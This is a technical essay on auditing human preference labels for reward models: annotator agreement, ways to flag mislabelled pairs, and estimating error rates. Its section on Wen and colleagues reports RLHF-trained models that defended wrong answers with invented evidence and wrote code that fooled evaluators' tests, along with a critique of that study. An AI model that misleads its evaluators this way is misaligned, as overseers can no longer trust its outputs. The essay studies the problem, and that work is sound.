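Human agreement varies widely between tasks. Some studies ask people which of two responses is better. *TaP* (2025) used replies to general prompts, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used long research reports. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed people the same pairs again after three days. Other studies ask whether something is correct. Zhou and colleagues checked database queries, and Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked translations of English sentences into logical formulas. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored replies to people seeking emotional support.

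| Source | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Pick the better of two replies, or a tie | Almost 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Pick the better of two research reports | 71.4% (kappa 0.41) |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Pick a reply, then pick again three days later | 68.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Decide whether a query answers its question | 86.2% (kappa about 0.73) |
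| Brunello and colleagues | Decide whether a formula matches its sentence | 90.9% on FOLIO, 93% on MALLS |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Score how far a reply soothes, reframes or endorses | Weighted kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |

If only one verdict can be right, every disagreement means that at least one person was wrong. Two people who disagree on a share $d$ of the items therefore have an average accuracy of at most $1 - d/2$. For the database queries, this upper limit is 93%. Agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, because two people with the same misconception will agree and both be wrong.

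Another reason the figures for the logical formulas may be too high is that each reviewer checked half of the records and then cross-checked the other's half. Nagl reports that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen.

People's preferences between replies may have no right answer, and agreement shows only how widely a preference is shared or how stable it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had found one reply slightly better chose it again in only 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The retest involved just ten people, and the result is consistent with chance. A rater that disagrees with such a label may be no less reliable than the person who gave it.

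A model can also match labels more often than two people agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls the 71.4% a practical upper bound for models trained on its labels. If those labels are majority votes of three experts, each expert matches them about 85% of the time, partly because the expert's own vote counts towards the majority. A model could therefore exceed 71.4% without being better than the experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, two LLM raters had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average score for endorsing, compared with 0.40 between the experts. As the paper notes, this doesn't mean the raters outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's variation.

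Unanimous agreement also depends on the number of judges. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of the items. Five people would be unanimous that often even if each independently gave the most common answer 76% of the time. An LLM rater matched 93% of the unanimous labels when it gave yes/no verdicts, but it did worse where people were divided. An auditor who tests a rater only on unanimous items will therefore overestimate its overall performance.

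### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two seven-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to questions about a long text and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

They then trained both models by reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the texts, they tried one reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

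Evaluators judged responses to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each response was produced before or after the training. For the texts, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

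| | Texts, specific reward | Texts, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False acceptance, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so approval rose mainly because people accepted more wrong responses. With the specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed.

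After training, the model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics" seemed to support it. The model's programs also became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly more time on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

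Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model did not receive the texts at all. The model being trained could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues provided the full texts, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

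Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design and reflected realistic supervision, but the original paper doesn't mention it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which they found less severe truncation. They accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people, and dispute only whether this experiment shows it happening in ordinary training.

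The figures from before the reinforcement learning are more useful to an auditor. Evaluators with the text in front of them already accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers, and the faults in the later training can't have caused that.

### Two students, two professors and a list of known errors

Accurate labels for hard tasks take far longer, as the more than 500 hours behind Hard2Verify show. Zhou and colleagues describe how they labeled 298 BIRD records:

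1. Two doctoral students independently judged whether each query answered its question. They agreed on 257 records.
2. Two supervising professors with expertise in databases decided the other 41.
3. The team compared its verdicts with published reports of errors in BIRD and re-examined every record on which they differed.

They found 166 wrong queries and 132 correct ones. These counts don't give BIRD's error rate, because the team deliberately added 109 records whose queries the maintainers had later changed. In a random sample of 200 records, 68 were wrong (34%).

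The professors ruled only on the students' disagreements, so the comparison with outside reports is a check on records that both students got wrong. If the students' errors were independent and equally frequent, both would have been wrong on only one or two of the 298 records. But experts often miss the same errors. In November 2025, BIRD's maintainers released a new version after a review led by five doctoral students and industry engineers, and it still contained 47 of the 68 errors.

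The maintainers may not have considered all 47 to be errors. Published error rates for BIRD range from 7% to over 50%, partly because researchers define errors differently. Zhou and colleagues count a query as wrong if the question is ambiguous and the query covers only one reading, but a stricter definition of an error would exclude such cases.

### Lawyers comparing and scoring

Much professional work can't be checked by running a query. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied how best to collect expert judgments in such cases. They recruited 51 practising lawyers and used 30 legal tasks, such as explaining to a client what a company may not do between signing a merger and closing it. For each task, a lawyer either scored three responses against a list of criteria with points (a rubric) or compared them in pairs.

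The researchers needed to know which response should win without relying on either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write every response from a prompt that set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". These levels determined the intended ranking. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent to good responses in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good to intermediate ones in 67 of 100.

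| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favour the intended winner | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Pooling judgments makes comparisons look much more accurate than single judgments are. Each task had about 17 judgments for each pair of quality levels. If 17 independent judgments each favour the intended winner 67% of the time, the majority favours it 93% of the time. Most alignment datasets have only a few judgments per pair, so the single-judgment accuracy of 66.9% is a better guide to the reliability of their labels.

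The design probably also favours comparison, because a lawyer could pick the intended winner in 99.3% of pairs by choosing the longer response. To test the effect of length, the researchers kept the excellent responses and had Claude write longer versions of the weaker ones. Twelve lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs, and the excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, the win rate at equal length would be halfway between the two, at 57.0%. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, although length may have raised the rubric scores too. The estimate is also uncertain because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

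The rubrics were also at a disadvantage because legal experts had written them to check the content of each task, not the six qualities that the prompts varied. On individual criteria, about three quarters of comparisons between quality levels were ties. Suppose two responses both name the right filing form, but one explains it in more depth. If a rubric only checks for the form, they should get the same score, but this study would still count the tie as a failure to recover the order.

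Comparison quickly shows which response experts prefer overall, but the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 doesn't measure how much more accurate comparison is. Nagl still recommends rubrics as the default for legal assessments that others need to check, because they show which criterion a response failed.

### Help for the people who judge

**Reference solutions** spare readers from working out the answer, but the reference can be wrong. Brunello and colleagues found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO records. With corrected references, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, though part of the gain may come from the corrected list of logical symbols that the model also received. A reference can also lead readers to reject a valid alternative. To prevent this, German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong.

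**Splitting the task** gives each reader a part that is short enough to check or within their field. Readers then need a rule for marking steps that follow from an earlier error. German examiners are not allowed to penalise the error again in those steps, whereas Hard2Verify marks them as wrong. Someone also has to read the whole response, because two sections can each look sound but contradict each other.

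**Model-written critiques** can point out errors that a reader would miss, as CriticGPT does with code. But readers may also adopt the model's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts. When people saw the model's verdict, or its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than without help on items the model had got wrong. Neither search results alone nor a debate made a difference on those items, possibly because people ignored them.

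*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the same over-reliance and suggests combining separate labels from people and LLM raters as another option. An auditor who uses critiques can have readers record a verdict before they see the critique, so that any change of mind is visible.

**Second readers** reduce the effect of one person's mistakes. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had 0.96. If one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ graders has

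$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This gives a reliability of 0.73 for two graders, 0.81 for three and 0.96 for 17, so the first few extra graders help most. But reliability measures consistency, and averaging won't remove a bias that all the graders share. More readers won't settle a disagreement over values either. The readers should work without seeing each other's verdicts. Exam boards mix in scripts with known scores to catch graders whose standards drift, and an auditor can do the same with records whose correct label is certain.

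### When the right label is "cannot judge"

If nobody available can decide, the label should record that. Brunello and colleagues let their LLM raters answer "yes", "no" or "?", where "?" meant either that the rater was uncertain or that the sentence had several defensible readings. An auditor should separate these two cases because they need different remedies, and should also distinguish them from ties and from pairs in which both responses are bad.

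| Label | Meaning | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot judge | The reader lacks the knowledge, time or material | A specialist, more time or a reference |
| Ambiguous prompt | The better response depends on what the request means | A clearer prompt |
| Tie | The reader understands both responses and finds them equally good | Nothing, since this is a verdict |
| Both bad | Neither response meets the criterion | A new response |

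One BIRD question asks which active district has the highest average reading score. This could mean the average at a single school or across the whole district. A database expert can't tell which is meant, so the label should be "ambiguous prompt".

People will use "cannot judge" only if it doesn't cost them money. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea of the answer could expect to earn $5 by guessing and claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure answers, and they caution against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities. But if "cannot judge" pays as well as a careful verdict, some people will use it to avoid work. Mixing in a few easy records with known labels helps to catch this.

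Many datasets force raters to choose between two responses. Lambert points out that a scale with an even number of points rules out ties. When a record contains only "chosen" and "rejected", a guess looks the same as a well-founded judgment. An auditor who disagrees with the guess may then log a label error, even though the record gave no basis for preferring either response.

Forced guesses can also teach the reward model a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. Suppose annotators can't tell which response is better in 1,000 pairs and choose the longer one in 700 of them. If length is the only difference that a Bradley–Terry reward model can use, it will fit these labels by scoring the longer response 0.85 points higher, since σ(0.85) is about 0.70.

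Leaving out all uncertain pairs makes the labels more dependable, but it also limits what a test can measure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where people found one reply much better, because their slight preferences were so unstable. A good score on those pairs is weak evidence that a model can handle close calls.

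## Finding and counting suspect labels across a whole dataset

The training split of HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs. At two minutes a pair, one person would need 5,360 hours to read them all, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. An auditor therefore needs a program to flag the labels that people should reread. These flags can also help estimate how many labels are wrong, but the number of flags is not the number of errors.

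### Score gaps from models trained on the same data

A reward model learns from all the labels at once, so it picks up the patterns that most of them support. If one label goes against those patterns, the trained model may score the rejected response higher, even though it saw the opposite label in training. The score-gap method makes use of this:

1. Train several reward models on the dataset, with the records in a different random order each time.
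2. For every pair, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score.
3. Average this gap over the models.
4. Sort the pairs by their average gap and read from the bottom.

Here are three invented pairs, scored by three models:

| Request | Chosen | Rejected | Gaps | Average | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get coffee out of a shirt | Clear steps | "I don't know." | 3.1, 2.6, 3.3 | 3.0 | 95% |
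| Name my cat | "Miso" | "Pepper" | 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.0 | 50% |
| How long to boil an egg | "Eggs contain protein." | "Six minutes for a soft yolk." | −2.4, −1.9, −2.6 | −2.3 | 9% |

The first model scored the coffee steps at 1.8 and the refusal at −1.3, so its gap is 3.1. The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the average gap. The egg label is probably an error. Neither cat name is better, so that label isn't an error, but an auditor who flagged every gap below 0.5 would treat both labels the same way.

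Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and computed the average gap for each training pair, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The gap was negative for about 25% of the pairs. It was almost exactly zero for a pair in which a user wants help with a running routine and both responses only ask what kind. In a pair with a gap of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one supplies an address.

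To test the gaps, the researchers sorted the validation pairs into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest. They also trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps predicted the validation labels less accurately than random guessing. Reversed labels would have this effect, but so would sincere labels from people whose taste differs from the majority's, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

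The method can also miss errors, because a reward model may memorise a wrong label and give it a positive gap. Splitting the data into ten parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other nine prevents this.

If many labels are wrong, the gaps become less informative. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped HH-RLHF labels at random and retrained two reward models. The smaller model's average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 33%. With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no preference, yet the scores correlated more strongly with response length than before (0.39, up from 0.16). In a badly labeled dataset, a low gap may therefore mean only that the chosen response is short. Comparing the lengths of the two responses in each flagged pair will show whether this is the case.

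The auditor also has to decide where to stop reading. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods, flags a fixed share of the pairs, from 10% to 40%. A fixed share determines how many pairs to read, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate, because the auditor chose it.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for sharp bends in the sorted curve instead. An LLM labels the data first, and people then correct labels in the low-gap region. They note that a low gap can mean that the label conflicts with what the model has learned, or that the model found no strong feature in either response. They report matching the quality of fully human-labeled data with 6–7% of the human labels. But they took the human labels as correct, so their result shows that gaps can locate disagreements between an LLM and people, without showing which of them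 is right.

### Votes from outside models and scores from an LLM rater

Outside reward models can also vote on the labels, as the committee of Yeh and colleagues did on HH-RLHF. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Only the sign of the gap between the scores counts, so models with different scales can vote together. If six models give gaps (chosen minus rejected) of −0.2, −3.1, −0.8, 0.4, −1.5 and 0.1, four of them vote against the label. A majority rule flags this pair, but a unanimity rule doesn't. The HH-RLHF committee flags more than three times as many labels by majority as by unanimity.

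A vote can also flag a record for a reason other than its label. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 records that a majority of six models had flagged and 50 that the majority had not flagged. Many of the flagged records had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these prompts were generic or invented, and some of the flagged labels were correct.

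An LLM rater can also find suspect labels by scoring both responses and flagging the pair if the rejected one scores higher. Yeh and Li did this with GPT-4o, showing it each pair in a random order. They then read HH-RLHF records on which the rater and the vote disagreed, and found that most had two responses of similar quality. If both responses encouraged harm, the rater still had to favour one, so it flagged about half of such pairs by chance. Allowing ties and judging each pair again in the opposite order would remove many of these flags. The rater needs no training and can explain each flag, but judging all of HH-RLHF's training pairs in both orders takes 321,600 calls.

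### The effect of a record on similar records

Wrong labels can also be found by their effect on a model's predictions for other records. Influence functions estimate how a model's error on a set of trusted examples would change if training gave one record slightly more weight. If the error would increase, the record's label is suspect.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a test of this on reward models built from Llama-3-8B. The researchers flipped labels to imitate annotators who favour long or flattering responses, and influence scores found the flipped records better than any other method they compared. Calculating the scores required trusted examples free of the bias, so an auditor has to suspect a particular bias before looking for it. The errors were also artificial, and real ones may be harder to find.

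Song and colleagues, at Google, published a method in July 2026 that needs neither trusted examples nor any training. On HH-RLHF it works like this:

1. Find the 15 most similar prompts for each record.
2. Show a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation and both responses, and note the probability it gives to the choice that the annotator made.
3. Repeat this 15 times, each time with one of the similar records and its label in the prompt as a worked example.
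4. Average the changes in log probability, and compare the result with the same average for the similar records.
5. Flag the records whose result is unusually low or unusually high.
6. Pair each flagged record with the neighbour that lowered its probability most, and have the arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decide whether either label is wrong.

Suppose the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 60% without an example and 20% with one. The log probability changes by ln 0.20 − ln 0.60, or about −1.1, which suggests that the annotator's label and the example's label contradict each other.

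Unusually high results are suspicious too, because the model assigns these labels such a low probability without examples that adding examples tends to raise it. Among the records the arbitrator judged, the flagged label was wrong about 35% of the time at either end of the range and 11% in the middle.

The method approximates the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that credits each member of a group with its average contribution to all possible subgroups. Fifteen neighbours form 32,768 subgroups, so Song and colleagues test only one neighbour at a time. On 200 HelpSteer2 records, this approximation ranked neighbours similarly to a fuller estimate (a mean correlation of 0.66) and used a nineteenth of the computation.

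### What the arbitrators confirmed

Responses in HelpSteer2 have scores, so Song and colleagues adapted the method to look for undeserved top scores. Of the 8,433 responses with the highest helpfulness score, they flagged 344 that, when used as worked examples, made the model worse at predicting other top-rated responses. They then searched for responses scored 0 or 1 that resembled a flagged response and answered a similar prompt, which produced 70 pairs.

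The arbitrator confirmed a contradiction in 18 of these pairs (25.7%), compared with 4 of 70 (5.7%) in a control sample from the unflagged responses. The errors included wrong calendar dates and ignored formatting instructions. Flagged pairs were 4.5 times as likely to contain a confirmed error, but because the control sample had so few errors, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 13. When the arbitrator judged 45 HelpSteer2 pairs again, it gave the same verdict on only 36.

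The HH-RLHF samples are much larger:

| HH-RLHF | Records flagged | Flagged records at fault | Random records at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training split | 8,500 of 160,800 | 32.4% | 14.9% |
| Test split | 450 of 8,552 | 31.5% | 18.4% |

About two thirds of the flagged labels were acceptable by the arbitrator's standard. If 14.9% of all training labels are faulty, or about 24,000, the flagged records include only 2,750 of them (11%). The verdicts on neighbours raised the number of faulty records found to 3,873 (16%). The method gives an auditor a good list of records to read first, but correcting everything on the list would leave most of the errors in place.

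In the test split, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, including some in neighbours. Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. About 20 of the 118 weren't among Gemini's 191, so only about half of the errors Gemini confirmed were also confirmed by another model.

Any two arbitrators agreed on 60–68% of the pairs. They would agree on 53–57% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is at most about 0.31. Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement, although Song and colleagues consider them the main cause because Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4% of pairs and Claude in 25.2%. If these two differed only in strictness, they would agree on 87% of pairs, so they must often have objected to different labels.

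Other evidence only partly supports the verdicts. Three models were asked to choose the better response themselves. Their choices disagreed with 35–39% of all the test labels, 73–83% of the 191 labels that Gemini judged wrong, and 87–95% of the 38 unanimous errors. They also disagreed with 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, so much of the disagreement comes from the flagging, which selects labels that a language model finds unlikely. The arbitrators are language models too, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that all these models may share the same leanings.

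### Compute cost and retraining gains

Scoring all of HH-RLHF's training pairs took about 2.4 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 9.7 GPU-hours. The arbitration added 8,500 calls to Gemini. Song and colleagues estimate that a method based on training gradients would take about 100 GPU-hours, and computing Shapley values by retraining at least 2,600.

They got slightly better results from a simpler signal, each record's loss partway through ordinary DPO training, which is high when the model fails to fit the label. A randomly chosen contradiction had a higher loss than a randomly chosen sound record 71% of the time, compared with 66% for their own score. Measuring the loss, including the training, takes about as much computing time as calculating their score. A developer who is going to train on the data anyway can get the loss with little extra computing, but only after training on the errors once.

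To see whether cleaning helps, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on the original data and on cleaned versions. Accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.45% to at most 68.96%. Another run on the same repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%, so most of the half-point gain could be variation between runs.

The gains were larger on 142 test pairs whose labels the arbitrator had reversed. Accuracy there rose from 69.0% to as much as 72.5%, which is five more pairs judged correctly. A repeated experiment gives firmer evidence. The researchers continued training one partly trained model in ten separate runs, five on the repaired data and five on the original. Accuracy on the 142 pairs averaged 71.9% with the repaired data and 68.3% with the original, and every run on repaired data scored higher than every run on the original.

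Gemini both repaired the training labels and chose the answers counted as correct for the 142 test pairs, so the model could have just learned Gemini's preferences. But a model trained without the flagged records, and with no judgments from Gemini, also reached 72.5%, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Why published error rates differ

Researchers have reported very different figures for HH-RLHF, largely because they counted different things:

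| Source | What counts as a suspect label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | All eight outside reward models oppose it | 7% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini finds a randomly drawn training label at fault | 15% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | The average score gap is negative | About 25% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Most of the eight outside models oppose it | 26% |
| Bai and colleagues | An Anthropic researcher disagrees with the crowdworker | About 37% |

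None of these figures is a count of human-verified errors. Only the 37% is based on human judgment, but it measures disagreement, which Yeh and colleagues attribute mostly to subjective questions and differing standards.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give an even higher figure for HH-RLHF, and very low ones for other datasets:

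| Dataset | Original labels | Records | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness grade | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Comparison | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Comparison | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

SHP contains replies from Reddit, with preferences inferred from users' votes. The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a model's predictions and flags the label if the model assigns a high enough probability to a different one. The percentages therefore measure disagreement with a model. Pan and colleagues call them estimated noise ratios and describe the flagged records only as potentially noisy.

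The high rates may come from how they counted. Their 321,600 HH-RLHF records are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have treated every response as a separate record labeled "good" or "bad". But a chosen response only has to be better than its partner. Even when the preference is correct, the rejected response will look mislabeled if both are good, and the chosen one will if both are bad. A model that couldn't tell chosen responses from rejected ones would contradict about half the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP.

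Grades don't have this problem because they describe a single response. That probably explains much of the gap between HelpSteer's 3.6% and HH-RLHF's 39%, though HelpSteer's labels may also be better. Pan and colleagues grouped the grades into two classes for their experiments, and if they did so before running Cleanlab, it would have missed any error that left a response in the same class.

The low rates show only that a model can predict the labels in the three graded datasets. Pan and colleagues go further and take them as evidence that the datasets are clean enough to serve as a reliable standard. But if most annotators give high grades to invented citations, the model learns to predict those grades and Cleanlab is unlikely to flag them.

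### From a flagged rate to an error rate

An auditor can convert a flagged rate into an error rate if two properties of the flagging method are known. The detection rate $d$ is the share of wrong labels that it flags, and the false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of correct labels that it flags. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the flagged share $f$ is

$$f = d\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f-a}{d-a}$$

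Suppose a method flags 25% of the labels, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. The true error rate is (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or about 15.4%. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, about 1,540 are wrong, and the method flags about 1,230 of them. It also flags about 1,270 of the 8,460 correct labels, so about half of the flagged labels are correct.

This is the same correction as the one for the legal rater, written for errors instead of correct answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and warns that it is sensitive to mistakes in the two rates when few human labels are available. The false-alarm rate matters most in this example:

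| False-alarm rate | Error rate, if 25% are flagged and detection is 80% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 25% | 0% |

If people confirm that 100 labels are correct and the method flags 15 of them, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 9% to 24%. Even if the detection rate is known exactly, the error rate could be from about 3% to 23%. With 1,000 confirmed labels and the same share of false alarms, the range for the error rate narrows to between 12% and 18%.

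*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes estimating all three rates together, while keeping the detection and false-alarm rates within a range that the human labels support. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat the data as a whole, but it doesn't replace collecting more human labels.

The detection and false-alarm rates can't be calculated from the flags alone. Yeh and Li say they couldn't measure either rate for any of their 13 methods because the datasets they used have no verified labels. Flipping some labels on purpose gives a detection rate, but only for random flips, which are probably easier to find than annotators' mistakes. Applying the formula to the 39% for HH-RLHF would first require measuring both of Cleanlab's rates on that dataset.

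It is often simpler to have people read a random sample of the flagged records and another of the unflagged ones. In the example, they would find errors in about 49% of the flagged labels and 4% of the unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by the size of each group gives an overall error rate of 0.25 × 49% + 0.75 × 4%, or about 15%. The auditor doesn't need to know the detection rate in advance, and can see in the unflagged sample which errors the method misses.

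### How flagging removes hard and rare cases

Every method described here treats unexpected labels as suspect. A label can be unexpected because it is wrong, but also because the prompt is unusual, the task is hard or the annotator holds a minority view. Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer a direct answer to a vague request, the tenth prefers a clarifying question, and all of them label honestly. A reward model trained on their labels will learn the majority's preference and score the tenth annotator's chosen response below the rejected one (a negative gap). If the auditor deletes every label with a negative gap, the dataset will seem to show that everyone wants a direct answer.

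Errors are a risk on hard tasks because a correct solution may look less convincing than a wrong one. Outside reward models can all prefer the wrong solution, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

Deleting flagged records without reading them can remove a lot of good data. In one version of their training set, Song and colleagues dropped 8,344 flagged pairs without consulting the arbitrator. They report that the arbitrator had found no contradiction in 4,969 of them.

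Song and colleagues protected the rarest prompts from deletion. A record on an unusual topic still has 15 nearest neighbours, but they may have little to do with it, in which case a clash with their labels is not evidence of an error. Such a record seldom appears among the neighbours of other records, so Song and colleagues scored each record as 1 minus the fraction n/15, where n is the number of records that have it as a neighbour. They never deleted a record that scored above 0.9. This protects records that are a neighbour of at most one other, since one gives a score of 0.93 and two give 0.87. The rule protected 1.5% of the prompts and left just 39 confirmed errors in the training data.

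This rule only protects isolated prompts. Two hundred questions in Swahili would be one another's neighbours, so most of them would score too low for protection. The rule also doesn't help with a minority opinion on a common topic, which has plenty of neighbours, most with the opposite label.

To protect these cases, the auditor can calculate the flagged share for each source, language, topic and, where the dataset identifies them, annotator. If the method flags 10% of all records but 45% of those in Swahili, either the Swahili labels are bad or the models handle Swahili poorly. A Swahili speaker who reads 30 of the flagged records can usually tell which. If most of those labels are right, the auditor should ignore the flags for that language and have people check a random sample of its records instead.

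Looking at who gave the flagged labels helps to check a suspected minority opinion. If an annotator's flagged labels all favour the same kind of response, such as clarifying questions, they probably reflect a consistent preference, because careless mistakes would be more scattered.

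## Whether to keep, flip, drop or relabel

An auditor can do four things with a flagged pair:

| Choice | When it is right | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The label is correct, or records a sincere preference that the dataset should include | Errors stay in the data |
| Flip | The rejected response is better by the dataset's criterion | A correct label becomes a wrong one |
| Drop | Neither order is right, because the responses tie, both fail or the prompt is too vague | Hard and unusual cases disappear |
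| Relabel | A specialist, a reference answer or a corrected script can settle the matter | The cost of a new verdict |

Relabeling a pair can lead the auditor to keep, flip or drop it, or to give it a new label such as "tie". Most flagged pairs will never get a second reading, so the auditor must choose one treatment for a whole group. Flipping a group repairs every inverted label in it but also inverts every correct one, so it makes sense only if the inverted labels clearly outnumber the correct ones. In Song and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF, the arbitrator found only about a third of the flagged labels at fault, so flipping them all would have reversed about two acceptable labels for every faulty one.

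### What random errors do

Suppose careful raters prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and a fault then flips 20% of the labels at random. A now wins if a rater prefers it and the label survives (0.9 × 0.8), or if a rater prefers B and the label flips (0.1 × 0.2). The observed rate is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. In general, if A's true rate is $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips, the observed rate is

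$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

A reward model that fits these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula learns a score gap of $\ln\big(p'/(1-p')\big)$:

| Share of labels flipped | A's observed win rate | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap shrinks as more labels are flipped, but A stays ahead until half of them are. By this formula, the gap halves when about 19% of labels are flipped, which is within the range that *Aligning to Illusions* measured on HH-RLHF.

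More data can make up for random flips. When raters only slightly prefer one response, flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random multiplies that preference by $1-2\varepsilon$, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. At 20% flips, that factor is 2.8, so 10,000 noisy labels are about as useful as 3,600 clean ones.

Reward models seem to tolerate moderate noise. Wang and colleagues trained ten on HH-RLHF for *Secrets of RLHF* Part II (2024), and the models' predictions contradicted about a quarter of the training labels, so the models hadn't simply memorised them. When Song and colleagues repaired the same dataset, accuracy on the original test labels rose by only half a point. That may be because the model hadn't learned many of the errors in the first place, though errors in the test labels could also have hidden a gain.

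### When the errors point the same way

Now suppose 20% of the labels come from raters who always pick the longer response, and the rest are as before. If A is the longer response, it wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 92% of the time, and the learned gap is 2.44. If A is shorter, it wins only 72% of the time, and the gap is 0.94. Between two equally good responses, the longer one wins 60% of the time.

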